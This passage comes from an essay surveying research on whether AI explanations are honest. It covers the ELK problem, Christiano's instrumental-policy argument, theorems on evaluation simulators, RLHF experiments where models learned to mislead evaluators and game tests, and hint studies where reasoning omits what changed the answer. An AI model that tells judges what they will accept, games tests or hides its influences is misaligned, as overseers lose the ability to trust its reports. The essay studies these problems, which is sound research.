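The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. In a second experiment, with 100 people, those who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though the differences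 between the groups were not quite statistically significant.

Explanations may have helped more with the logic questions than with the visual puzzles because readers could check each step against a text, which is perhaps easier than checking it against a grid of shapes. Readers had everything they needed on the screen in both cases, so access to the information doesn't seem to explain the difference. The puzzle explanations also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the quality of the writing may account for some of it.

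The layout of an explanation also affects how well people spot its errors. Nguyen (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to find errors in a model's solutions to mathematical problems. Those who read the reasoning as ordinary text detected 73.5% of the errors. Detection rose to 80.6% with an interactive version of the text, 82.5% with one laid out like a computer program, and 85.6% with a graph of the steps. Because these figures only compare ways of presenting the reasoning, we can't tell from them how people would have done without it. But they do show that a developer can help people spot more mistakes by changing the layout, without having to find cleverer judges.

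In a preregistered experiment, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of an invented AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Sources also made people rely more on right answers, though less strongly than explanations did, and made them rely less on wrong ones.

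Participants relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so this finding is based on few examples. It is consistent with an earlier session in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and took contradictions as a sign that they shouldn't trust it.

In most of these successes, readers could test the explanation against something, such as the wording of a logic question, the previous line of a calculation, or a linked page. Readers in the headlines experiment had nothing like this. This matches the story of Bob and the warm day, and suggests that explanations are safest for questions whose answers people could have checked anyway with enough effort, which are accessible in Christiano's sense. The experimenters could count the errors because they knew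 all the answers, and nobody could do that for questions about Alice's thoughts.

Also, none of these explanations came from a model trained against the people judging it. Contradictions help readers today because models sometimes produce them, but a model trained under cross-examination could learn to avoid them.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

These experiments mostly tested whether people could tell if an answer was right. When a model explains its own prediction, the explanation also implies that the model reached the prediction in a certain way. A reader can't look up why the model predicted that Bob would refuse ice cream on a warm day, even if she can look up whether he did.

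Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' decisions understandable, distinguish an explanation's "plausibility" from its "faithfulness". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction. The weather is a plausible explanation of the model's predictions about Bob, and the three-day pattern is a faithful one.

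Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade its explanation wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, people can't write the correct explanations that a developer would need as training examples. If the developer asks them to rate faithfulness, they will rate plausibility instead. In the paper's example, a court receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction. The court may then base a legal decision on reasoning the model never used.

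Even an explanation that improves people's decisions may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to a model's answer. In fact, it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation and so make better decisions, although the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works. Similarly, ChatGPT-5's explanations for the law school questions were useful to readers, but that isn't evidence that they described how it had chosen its answers.

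Plausibility has nevertheless been the most popular criterion in the field. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new ways of explaining models. Of the 181 that reported a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than measured any of the review's other 11 criteria. Researchers often measure it by comparing the model's explanation with a person's, for instance by counting how many words both mark as important.

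Such a comparison tests whether the model's explanation resembles what people already think. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model, and that the model's real mechanism may look quite implausible. The comparison may also be a poor measure of plausibility. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how language models explain themselves, an explanation's plausibility depends on the reader's expertise, and several different explanations can be equally valid.

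*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* accepts that plausible explanations can make a decision easier to understand and increase people's trust in it. The main problem it describes is plausible explanations of wrong predictions, which it calls misleading explanations. These become more common when researchers select explanation methods for plausibility alone. In one experiment the paper describes, explanations that hid a model's unfair use of information led 47 law students to trust the model more with bail decisions.

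The paper's remedy is to make explanations look convincing when the prediction is right and unconvincing when it is wrong. This would help people who have to decide when to overrule a model. But a developer can train for it only on questions whose answers she can check, because she has to know which explanations should look unconvincing. For inaccessible information, she would again be rewarding whatever convinces her. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes this as a mismatch of incentives, because the reader wants to understand how the model decided, not to be persuaded that it decided correctly, even when it did.

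Some tests of faithfulness don't depend on whether people find an explanation convincing. If an explanation picks out certain words as the reason for a prediction, researchers can delete those words and see whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that any explanation simple enough to read leaves something out and so will fail on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is rather than require it to be strictly faithful.

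Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, devised a test of this sort for written explanations. They noticed that GPT-4 cited the same evidence, the reviewer's very positive language, to explain both why a hotel review was genuine and why it was fake. A reader who saw only one explanation might well have accepted it. But a reason that supports both verdicts equally can't explain why the model chose one of them.

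Their test measures how far an explanation *e* moves the model's own odds towards its prediction *a* on a question *q*:

*C*(*e*) = log [P(*a* | *q*, *e*) / P(not *a* | *q*, *e*)] − log [P(*a* | *q*) / P(not *a* | *q*)]

Suppose the model puts the odds that a review is fake at 4 to 1. If adding the explanation raises the odds to 8 to 1, the score is log 2, which is positive, so the explanation supports the verdict. If the odds stay at 4 to 1, the score is zero and the explanation gives no support. Zhao and Daumé applied the test to three fairly small models (versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on hotel and product reviews. Between 62% and 86% of the explanations failed to favour the model's verdict over the opposite one.

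They then trained the models to prefer explanations with high scores. Consistency between explanation and verdict improved by 43% to 292%. To see whether the explanations had also become more faithful, they measured how much the explanations helped a second model learn to predict the first one's verdicts. That measure improved by 1.5% to 9.7%. The two measures use different scales, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable, but the training clearly improved consistency, which it rewarded, far more than faithfulness. An explanation can support a verdict without having had any part in producing it. For example, the lack of detail about the room may be good evidence that a hotel review is fake, even if the model reached its verdict from the punctuation.

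## If honest and strategic answers score equally, which does training produce?

Suppose a developer finds a judge who never makes a mistake. Convincing falsehoods would no longer earn a reward, but the instrumental policy would still score as well as the honest one, because the answer the judge accepts would always be true. Christiano concluded that developers who do everything right may still have little control over which policy training produces.

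The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the tie with a diamond on a pedestal. An AI predicts both what a camera will show and what will really happen. The diamond stays on the pedestal in one future and is gone in another, but the camera shows the same picture in both. If someone asks whether the diamond is still there, the instrumental policy answers "yes" in both futures, because a person looking at the picture would say so. The intended policy answers "no" when the diamond is gone. If the training set contains only futures in which the picture is accurate, both policies get every question right.

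Asking the AI which policy it follows doesn't help. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a questioner asks a language model whether it is now completely honest. The model calculates what the questioner is most likely to believe and answers "Yes". The post suggests the AI will settle on one policy for inscrutable reasons, or "just flip a coin", if the training answers contain no errors.

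The outcome depends on the inductive bias of the training process, which is its tendency to find some policies rather than others that fit the data equally well. Similarly, someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 expects 10 next, although infinitely many other rules also produce the first four. Researchers disagree about whether the inductive bias of training makes honest policies more likely.

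### Counting bits

Many arguments about inductive bias assume that training favours policies with short descriptions. Christiano suspected the instrumental policy may have a much shorter description than the intended one. The model can already predict the judge, so the instrumental policy needs only an instruction to find her in the world model and give the answer she would accept.

The intended policy needs rules that translate the world model into words. To report that someone is blackmailing Alice, for example, it needs a rule for which patterns in the world model amount to blackmail rather than a joke or a hard bargain. It needs similar rules for every other word a question might contain.

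Suppose, for illustration, that the instruction takes 100 bits and the translation rules take 10,000. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and a character of plain text usually takes eight bits, so 10,000 bits is only about 1,250 characters. Real translation rules would probably need far more. The world model itself might take a trillion bits, but both policies contain it, so its size doesn't affect the comparison.

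A standard way to turn lengths into probabilities is to halve a policy's probability for every extra bit. Before any training data, the odds in favour of the instrumental policy are then

2⁻¹⁰⁰ / 2⁻¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁹'⁹⁰⁰,

or roughly 10²'⁹⁸⁰ to 1. A training question can change these odds only if the two policies answer it differently. With a perfect judge they never do during training, so a billion correct answers would leave the odds where they started.

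To reverse these odds, the developer needs questions where the recorded answer is true and the instrumental policy's answer is false. Suppose these are yes-or-no questions, and each policy gives a 99% chance that the recorded answer will match its own. Each question then multiplies the odds in favour of honesty by 99, a gain of about 6.6 bits (log₂ 99). About 1,500 such questions would cancel the 9,900-bit advantage.

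That is a small number for a modern training set, but the questions are hard to find. If the judge records the true answer, a policy that predicts the judge gives it too, so the developer has to get the answers from someone better informed, such as a team that spends a week on each question with extra cameras. Their answers would count against a policy that predicts the original judge, but not against one that predicts the team. If the instruction to predict the team takes 200 bits, that policy starts with a 9,800-bit advantage over honesty, which the team's answers don't reduce. Some proposals for changing training try to put such a policy at a disadvantage.

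The judge's mistakes, by contrast, favor the instrumental policy. On the same assumptions, each mistake that the instrumental policy predicts and the honest one doesn't gives the instrumental policy a 6.6-bit advantage. Even if the honest policy's description were 60 bits shorter, ten such mistakes in the training data would make the instrumental policy more likely.

Nobody has measured the real lengths of the two policies, and the honest one might be shorter. A model first trained on a huge amount of human writing may already have much of what it needs to put its world model into words, so the honest policy would have little to add. By this way of counting, a gap of only 20 bits favors the shorter policy by about a million to one, so the result depends almost entirely on which policy is shorter, not on how much shorter it is. A coin flip fairly describes the developer's uncertainty, but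 the training process itself may strongly favor one policy.

Training also changes the network's parameters in small steps from some initial setting, rather than comparing policies by length, so it may find a policy close to its starting point before it finds a shorter one further away. The bit count is a rough model of training, and I trust its general conclusion that the odds are lopsided more than its conclusion that they are against honesty.

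### Counting steps

A procedure that is short to describe can take a lot of computation to carry out. "Consider every possible continuation to the end of the game, then choose the best move" fully describes how to play perfect chess, but no computer could finish following it. Practical chess programs have much longer descriptions and choose a move in seconds.

Christiano noted that the instrumental policy may have a short description but waste computation. It first works out what is true, then uses that to decide what to say. With a perfect judge, it always decides to tell the truth, so a policy that skipped the second step would earn the same reward with less computation. If training favours policies that need less computation, it should therefore favour honesty.

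He described honest reporting as only "a bit cheaper", and only if training is set up so well that honesty earns the best possible reward. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, the extra step earns reward that honesty can't. Honesty's advantage may also disappear on questions that nobody can check, because the instrumental policy then only needs to work out what the judge will believe about Alice, not how she really feels. But if the model has already worked out her feelings to predict what she will say, skipping them would save little computation.

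The more heavily training penalises computation, the more the honest policy's saving in computation offsets its longer description. One convention in theoretical computer science, due to Leonid Levin, treats each doubling of a program's running time as equivalent to one extra bit of length. By that measure, an instrumental policy that took a thousand times as long as the honest one would lose only about 10 bits of its 9,900-bit advantage. Real networks may penalise computation more heavily. A network has a fixed number of layers, each of which does a limited amount of work, so it can't learn a policy that needs more steps than the layers allow, however short the policy's description. This limit could favour honesty in a network with little spare capacity, but it helps less as networks grow.

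Developers can't simply make training favour the policy that uses the least computation. Christiano thought that favouring simple models was important and useful, and that favouring models that use little computation instead would make a system less competitive. For example, a chess program that minimised computation would play the first legal move it found.

One commenter questioned whether honesty takes less computation, because an honest speaker still has to choose among true statements, so both policies must work out some version of what the trainer wants to hear. The commenter guessed that the honest policy would usually be faster, since it searches a smaller set of statements, but was not sure. The objection doesn't apply when the form of the answer is fixed in advance. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", an honest speaker doesn't have to choose among true statements, so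 any computational advantage of honesty should be clearest on such questions.

The comment also implies a slightly higher bit count for honesty. If an honest speaker has to consider her listener, the intended policy needs the translation rules plus an instruction for finding the listener in the world model. In the example, its length would rise from 10,000 bits to 10,100.

### Drawing the problem as a diagram

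These arguments rely on informal ideas of what an AI knows and what counts as an honest answer, as did *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which gave the ELK problem its name. The report described an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. The prediction model would "know" about the tampering, and the ELK problem is how to get the model to report it.

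Friedl and colleagues modelled this problem mathematically with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow from a circle to a square means the decision-maker can see that fact before choosing.

The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. In the diagram, each of these measurements is a circle with an arrow to the square that represents the AI's answer. A fourth circle represents whether the sun was shining. It has arrows to the measurements, because sunshine affects them, but no arrow to the square, because no instrument records sunshine and the AI can only infer it.

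The developers see the same reports and can't observe the sunshine either, so the diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the reward. They can reward the AI for stating the temperature correctly, because they can look it up in the report, but no reward they design can depend directly on whether the sun was out. Friedl and colleagues call such facts latent. ELK is concerned with facts that are latent for the people asking, since the AI may have better instruments or may draw better conclusions from the same ones. For instance, a drone and its operator may receive the same laser measurements of a room, but only the drone can use them to judge the shapes of objects.

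The diagram also represents changes in circumstances. If the AI trains on reports from a place where the temperature averages 10°C and then moves to one where it averages 20°C, the arrows stay the same but the probabilities of different temperatures change. Friedl and colleagues call an AI "robustly capable" if it chooses the best available answers under every such change. Suppose the AI learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, while its answers are checked against another weather station. A robustly capable AI will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from what else it knows.

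They use "agent" for any system that maps circumstances to a way of answering, so their results also cover systems with no goals of their own, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed.

### Truthful answers and honest ones

The diagram of the real environment may differ from the AI's own picture of it, which allows Friedl and colleagues to separate truthfulness from honesty. A truthful answer gives the real value of the fact in question. An honest answer gives the value that the AI considers most probable. In symbols, if *Y* is the fact and *A* marks the AI's own probabilities, the answer *y* is honest when

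P*ₐ*(*Y* = *y* | what the AI observes) ≥ P*ₐ*(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the AI observes)

for every other possible value *ŷ*. An AI that gives sunshine a 40% chance, cloud 35% and fog 25% is honest if it answers "sunshine", even though it thinks it is probably wrong.

They illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him when a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he repeats one of their rare mistakes, he is honest but not truthful, because he lacked the information he needed. Another referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he is convinced that someone has bribed them and overrules a correct call. He is also honest but not truthful, because he misjudged the information he had.

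By Theorem 4.1, the gap between honest and truthful answers closes if an AI's observations settle the answer and the AI is capable enough, because its best guesses will then always be correct. The proof builds on Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an AI which does nearly as well as possible under every change of circumstances must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. Let δ be the most reward the AI ever gives up compared with the best possible policy. The AI then assigns the true answer a probability of at least 1 − *C*δ, where *C* is a constant that depends on the environment. Once *C*δ is less than one half, the AI considers the true answer more probable than all the others combined, so an honest AI will give it.

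Theorem 4.1 requires that observations settle the answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that this means anyone with a correct model of the environment and the same observations would give the true answer a probability of 1. Temperature, rainfall and wind speed often leave some doubt about the sunshine, and Alice's words often leave some doubt about her thoughts, so the theorem doesn't apply to many of the questions people would most like to ask.

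A reward for true answers can still encourage honesty. Suppose an infallible video system reviews every offside decision after the match, and the referee gets a bonus for each correct call. He will sometimes be wrong, but his best chance of a bonus is to make the call he thinks is most likely to be right. This would be a good reason for optimism if developers could check all of an AI's answers that reliably, but they can't check all of them.

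Economists have long known how to reward honesty, but Friedl and colleagues explain why such rewards don't solve ELK. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, for example, each bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to her. The auction takes the bidder's wishes as given and works because the auctioneer hands over the object. But an AI has to stay honest after training, when a user asks a question and no reward follows. The developer therefore needs training to produce a lasting disposition to answer honestly, and rewarding honest answers during training doesn't guarantee one.

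### What feedback can and can't guarantee

To see what happens with an ordinary judge, Friedl and colleagues consider an AI that learns to say whether pieces of computer code are correct. A human engineer judges each piece of code, and the AI earns a reward when its answer matches hers. An AI that answers with the engineer's probable verdict is following the instrumental policy. Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator, since the judge could also be a committee or another program.

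Theorem 5.1 covers an engineer who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the AI can see, its best guess about her verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose she approves 60% of the programs that contain a certain kind of timing bug. An AI that recognises the bug then scores higher on average by answering "correct". If she approves only 40% of them, the AI does better by reporting the bug, unless it can tell in which programs she will miss it. For example, if she nearly always misses the bug in very long files, her mistakes on those files are learnable.

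When the engineer makes learnable mistakes, the theorem shows that every AI that earns the maximum reward in training is dishonest. This is stronger than Christiano's argument that BAD can match M\*, because it means no honest AI can earn the maximum. But the definition of honesty is strict, so an AI that misreports only timing bugs in long files counts as dishonest. The theorem doesn't show that such an AI would also try to please its judge on questions unlike those in training.

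Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Suppose the engineer judges every program in the training set correctly, but would miss some subtle bugs in code written to deceive her. The AI could aim to state the truth about the code or, as an evaluation simulator, to match the engineer's verdict. Both goals require the same answers on the training set but opposite answers on the deceptive code. An AI with either goal would do perfectly in training, so a training process that could produce any AI with a perfect record could produce the evaluation simulator.

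Such an AI would still find the bug in the deceptive code, predict that the engineer would miss it, and answer "correct". Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system remains capable in new circumstances but pursues something other than what its developers rewarded. A larger training set would not necessarily prevent it, because the theorem applies as long as the engineer would err in at least one situation outside training.

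### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between AIs that perform equally well. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two AIs if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either one. The main step in the proof is to show that the evaluation simulator is among the AIs with a perfect record. The conclusion then follows quite directly from the assumption.

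The theorem therefore doesn't address inductive bias. A training process that strongly favoured short policies would not be indifferent in any ordinary sense, and if honesty were the shorter policy, it might produce an honest AI almost every time. The theorem would still apply to developers who didn't know this, because as far as they could tell, training might have produced a simulator. It would not apply to a developer who could show that her training process never produces simulators, but she would need evidence other than the AI's record on the training questions.

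Some of the other assumptions make the problem easier than it really is, and without them training would probably fail to produce honest answers in more ways. The model assumes that the AI and its developers share one set of variables, so every question refers to something the AI also represents. This may not hold if the AI's concepts differ from people's. Questions can ask only for the value of a variable, such as whether the sun was shining, not about causes. The model also assumes that the judge understands how the world works and errs only for lack of information, which Friedl and colleagues themselves call overly optimistic.

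Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the AI's answer affects only its reward. That is reasonable for a weather reporter but less so for an AI that advises a company, because the AI's answers change what the company does next.

Theorem 5.2 doesn't give the probability that training will produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem would hold whether this happened once in a billion runs or every time. To find out how often it happens, researchers have to train models and then ask them questions whose answers the researchers know but the training judge would have got wrong.

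## Do today's models explain themselves truthfully?

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano proposed a test of which policy a model has learned. His example is a language model that predicts both English and French sentences but has seen few translations between the two. To predict the next word of a French sentence, the model uses the sentence's grammar, word meanings and tone. Suppose the developers speak only English. With a textbook and a dictionary, they can check the model's answers about grammar and meaning, but not about tone. They train it to answer accurately about grammar and meaning, then ask it about tone.

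Bilingual speakers know the correct answers about tone. They say nothing about tone during training, then grade the model's answers about it afterwards. When the question really matters, nobody will know the correct answers, so the experimenters have to use facts that the judge lacks only because the experiment hides them.

The answer key is most useful if it also records what the developers would have believed. French speakers use *c'est pas terrible* to mean "it's not very good," although it looks as if it means "it's not terrible." An honest model would report that the speaker is disappointed. A model that follows the instrumental policy would report that the speaker is fairly pleased, because a developer with a dictionary would accept that. A model that uses tone for prediction but never learned to describe it might give an answer that neither the developer nor a French speaker would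 expect, or it might describe the sentence correctly but leave out its tone. All but the first of these answers are failures, but only the mistake that matches the developer's own is good evidence of the instrumental policy.

Christiano guessed that training on grammar and meaning alone wouldn't be enough, so he suggested also rewarding plausible answers about tone. If someone asks whether the author is angry or sad and the model replies that *en colère* means "angry", anyone can tell that it hasn't answered the question. Penalising such replies removes useless answers and leaves models that either tell the truth or invent things convincingly. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. One commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%, expecting the answers to become much more plausible but only somewhat more correct. Christiano replied that a model whose answers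 stay coherent however people investigate them must understand what the words mean to people, and that such a model may find it easiest to answer truthfully.

He did not expect the instrumental policy to appear in models of GPT-3's generation, because he thought these models would fail for more mundane reasons first. He also worried that French was too easy a subject. Training text contains many honest answers about French and few convincing false ones, so a model might learn to answer honestly about French but not about topics that no human understands. Asking a Go-playing model to explain which groups of stones are alive would be a harder test.

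### Training on human approval

Later experiments have tested parts of this design. The best known is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

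Wen and colleagues used questions with known answers so they could compare what people approved of with what was correct. In a reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model made for the task and once with a general one based on users' preferences between chatbots. In a programming task, they rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

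People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions for each task. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
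|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The reading model learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent better evidence, including economic statistics that convinced one evaluator. The programming model wrote tangled programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the program it had written before this training passed 58.3%. But the programs it wrote before training often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

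Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Their reproduction of the reading model nearly always chose the same letter, whatever the question. The training code had cut each story to 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), though the stories averaged about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to compare the cut and uncut versions, and it classified 86–88% of the cut stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward arguments for sounding right but couldn't check the answers against the story.

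They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. With the general reward model, training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed around 50%, no better than guessing.

The critics' control experiment doesn't quite support their claim that the missing text entirely explains why the reward rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So the older model or some other detail of the original setup must also have contributed. The critics had computing time to correct only one of the three experiments, and they did not repeat the human evaluations.

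In a reply published with the critique, the original team said that many developers cut long texts to save computation. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check long documents either. Withholding the story from the reward model is a fair imitation of Christiano's problem. Cutting it for the answering model is not, because that model then couldn't have known the answers to most questions during training. It learned to give convincing answers without the information to support them. This confirms that rewarding persuasive answers produces more of them, but the model wasn't withholding answers it knew to be true.

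The programming result is better evidence. The code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if that accounted for most of the effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, their models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The choice of reward evidently mattered, and the models had some ability that the weaker reward didn't bring out. The instrumental policy would look like this from outside. But nobody tested whether the model could detect that its own programs were wrong, and with only ten evaluators, the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

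### Do models mention what changed their answers?

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems to show directly why a model gave its answer. To test whether it does, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. They can do this without looking inside the model because they planted the likely cause themselves.

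Chen and colleagues used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind only reordered the options and rarely worked. With the five written kinds, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, roughly a third of the runs. Young classified these cases using two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any phrase that referred to the hint and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three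 models.

| What the hint claimed | Cases | Reasoning depends on the hint (Claude Sonnet 4) | Reasoning refers to the hint, or the panel says it depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
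| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size didn't explain the differences. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had reported, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and his criteria broader. Neither figure measures how often the model is honest.

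The row about the professor is the most revealing, because the models nearly always mentioned her, but in almost half the cases Claude judged that the reasoning didn't rely on her. A model might write that the professor favours C, set out to solve the problem independently, and then reach C by an argument it wouldn't have found convincing without her. It would then have mentioned the hint but misdescribed its effect. This could come from a policy of giving respectable reasons, or equally from a lack of self-knowledge, since a model that can't tell what influenced its answer can only construct a reason afterwards, as people often do.

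Some of the switches might also have happened without the hint's influence, because even small changes to a question can change a model's answer. In those cases, the model would be right not to mention the hint. This problem would be worst for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed the fewest answers and has the lowest score.

The models acknowledged the stolen answer key more than any other hint, but they should have acknowledged it least if they were hiding whatever a judge would disapprove of. Young cites a similar finding by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is hard to reconcile with a general policy of pleasing the reader. It looks more like omission, where the model comments on a hint that seems odd or wrong and doesn't mention one that fits.

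Users who read only the final answer will often miss a hint that the model mentioned in its reasoning. Young's keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked for one option out of four, and an answer that names an option and briefly justifies it leaves out most of the reasoning, not only the hint. The models did not lack the information, though, since they had just written about the professor in their reasoning.

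None of these tests trained a model to explain itself to a judge. Developers can train a reasoning model by rewarding only its final answers, which puts little pressure on its reasoning to be either persuasive or honest. In one example from *CRoS* (2026), seven models each correctly answered 1 to a number puzzle, then switched to 0 when given a hint for 0. Models trained with outcome rewards often justified such answers with plausible reasoning that didn't mention the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found, on arithmetic problems, that training can make models mention hints more often.

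### Leaving something out

An explanation can omit a cause without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests fail to distinguish omission from falsehood. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they point out that any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

One study first tested three small models, and the usual test labelled at least 80% of their explanations unfaithful in every setting. The researchers then checked whether the rejected explanations had still affected the answers. Replacing the whole explanation with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and up to 60% in one. So the reasoning often affected the answers, even though it never mentioned the hint the models had been given.

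Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one of the models, Gemma-3-4b, mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of questions. The other two models did so for less than 50%. Because the rate rises with more attempts, Zaman and Srivastava interpret the explanations as incomplete rather than unfaithful. The rise does show that the model can put the hint into words. But a model can score high on this measure even if it rarely mentions the hint. If each explanation had a 10% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), but a user who asked only once would still get an explanation that left it out 90% of the time.

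More attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in data about the question or in black squares marking the suggested option. The models changed their answers but almost never gave the hint as the reason. This fits a lack of self-knowledge better, though the models may treat such hints as not worth mentioning.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence an answer through reasoning that doesn't mention the hint. The reasoning then helps cause the answer, but that doesn't make it a good guide for a reader. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for C, which then leads it to answer C. Someone reading the argument wouldn't know why it was one-sided.

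Omissions matter more when the reader would want to know about the missing cause. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether models say when they are tailoring an answer to someone's views. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model receives signs that the user is liberal or conservative. The signs come either in the user's message or from a tool, such as one that retrieves email. They are either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material from which the model has to infer them. The full set has 5,100 samples, and the researchers ran it on 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters.

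Gema and colleagues counted an answer as open about its tailoring only if the written reasoning included the decision to tailor it. For all 15 models, the reasoning included this less often when signs of the user's views came from a tool than when they came in the user's message, even though the wording was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. The reasoning of every model also included the decision less often when the model had to infer the user's views. Most models could clearly infer them, since the 11 tested separately identified the user's side more than 80% of the time.

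To measure how often a reader would face unannounced tailoring, they multiplied the share of answers that matched the user's views by the share of those matching answers that didn't state the decision. If half of all answers match and 60% of those state the decision, the result is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers. This rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for user messages, depending on the model.

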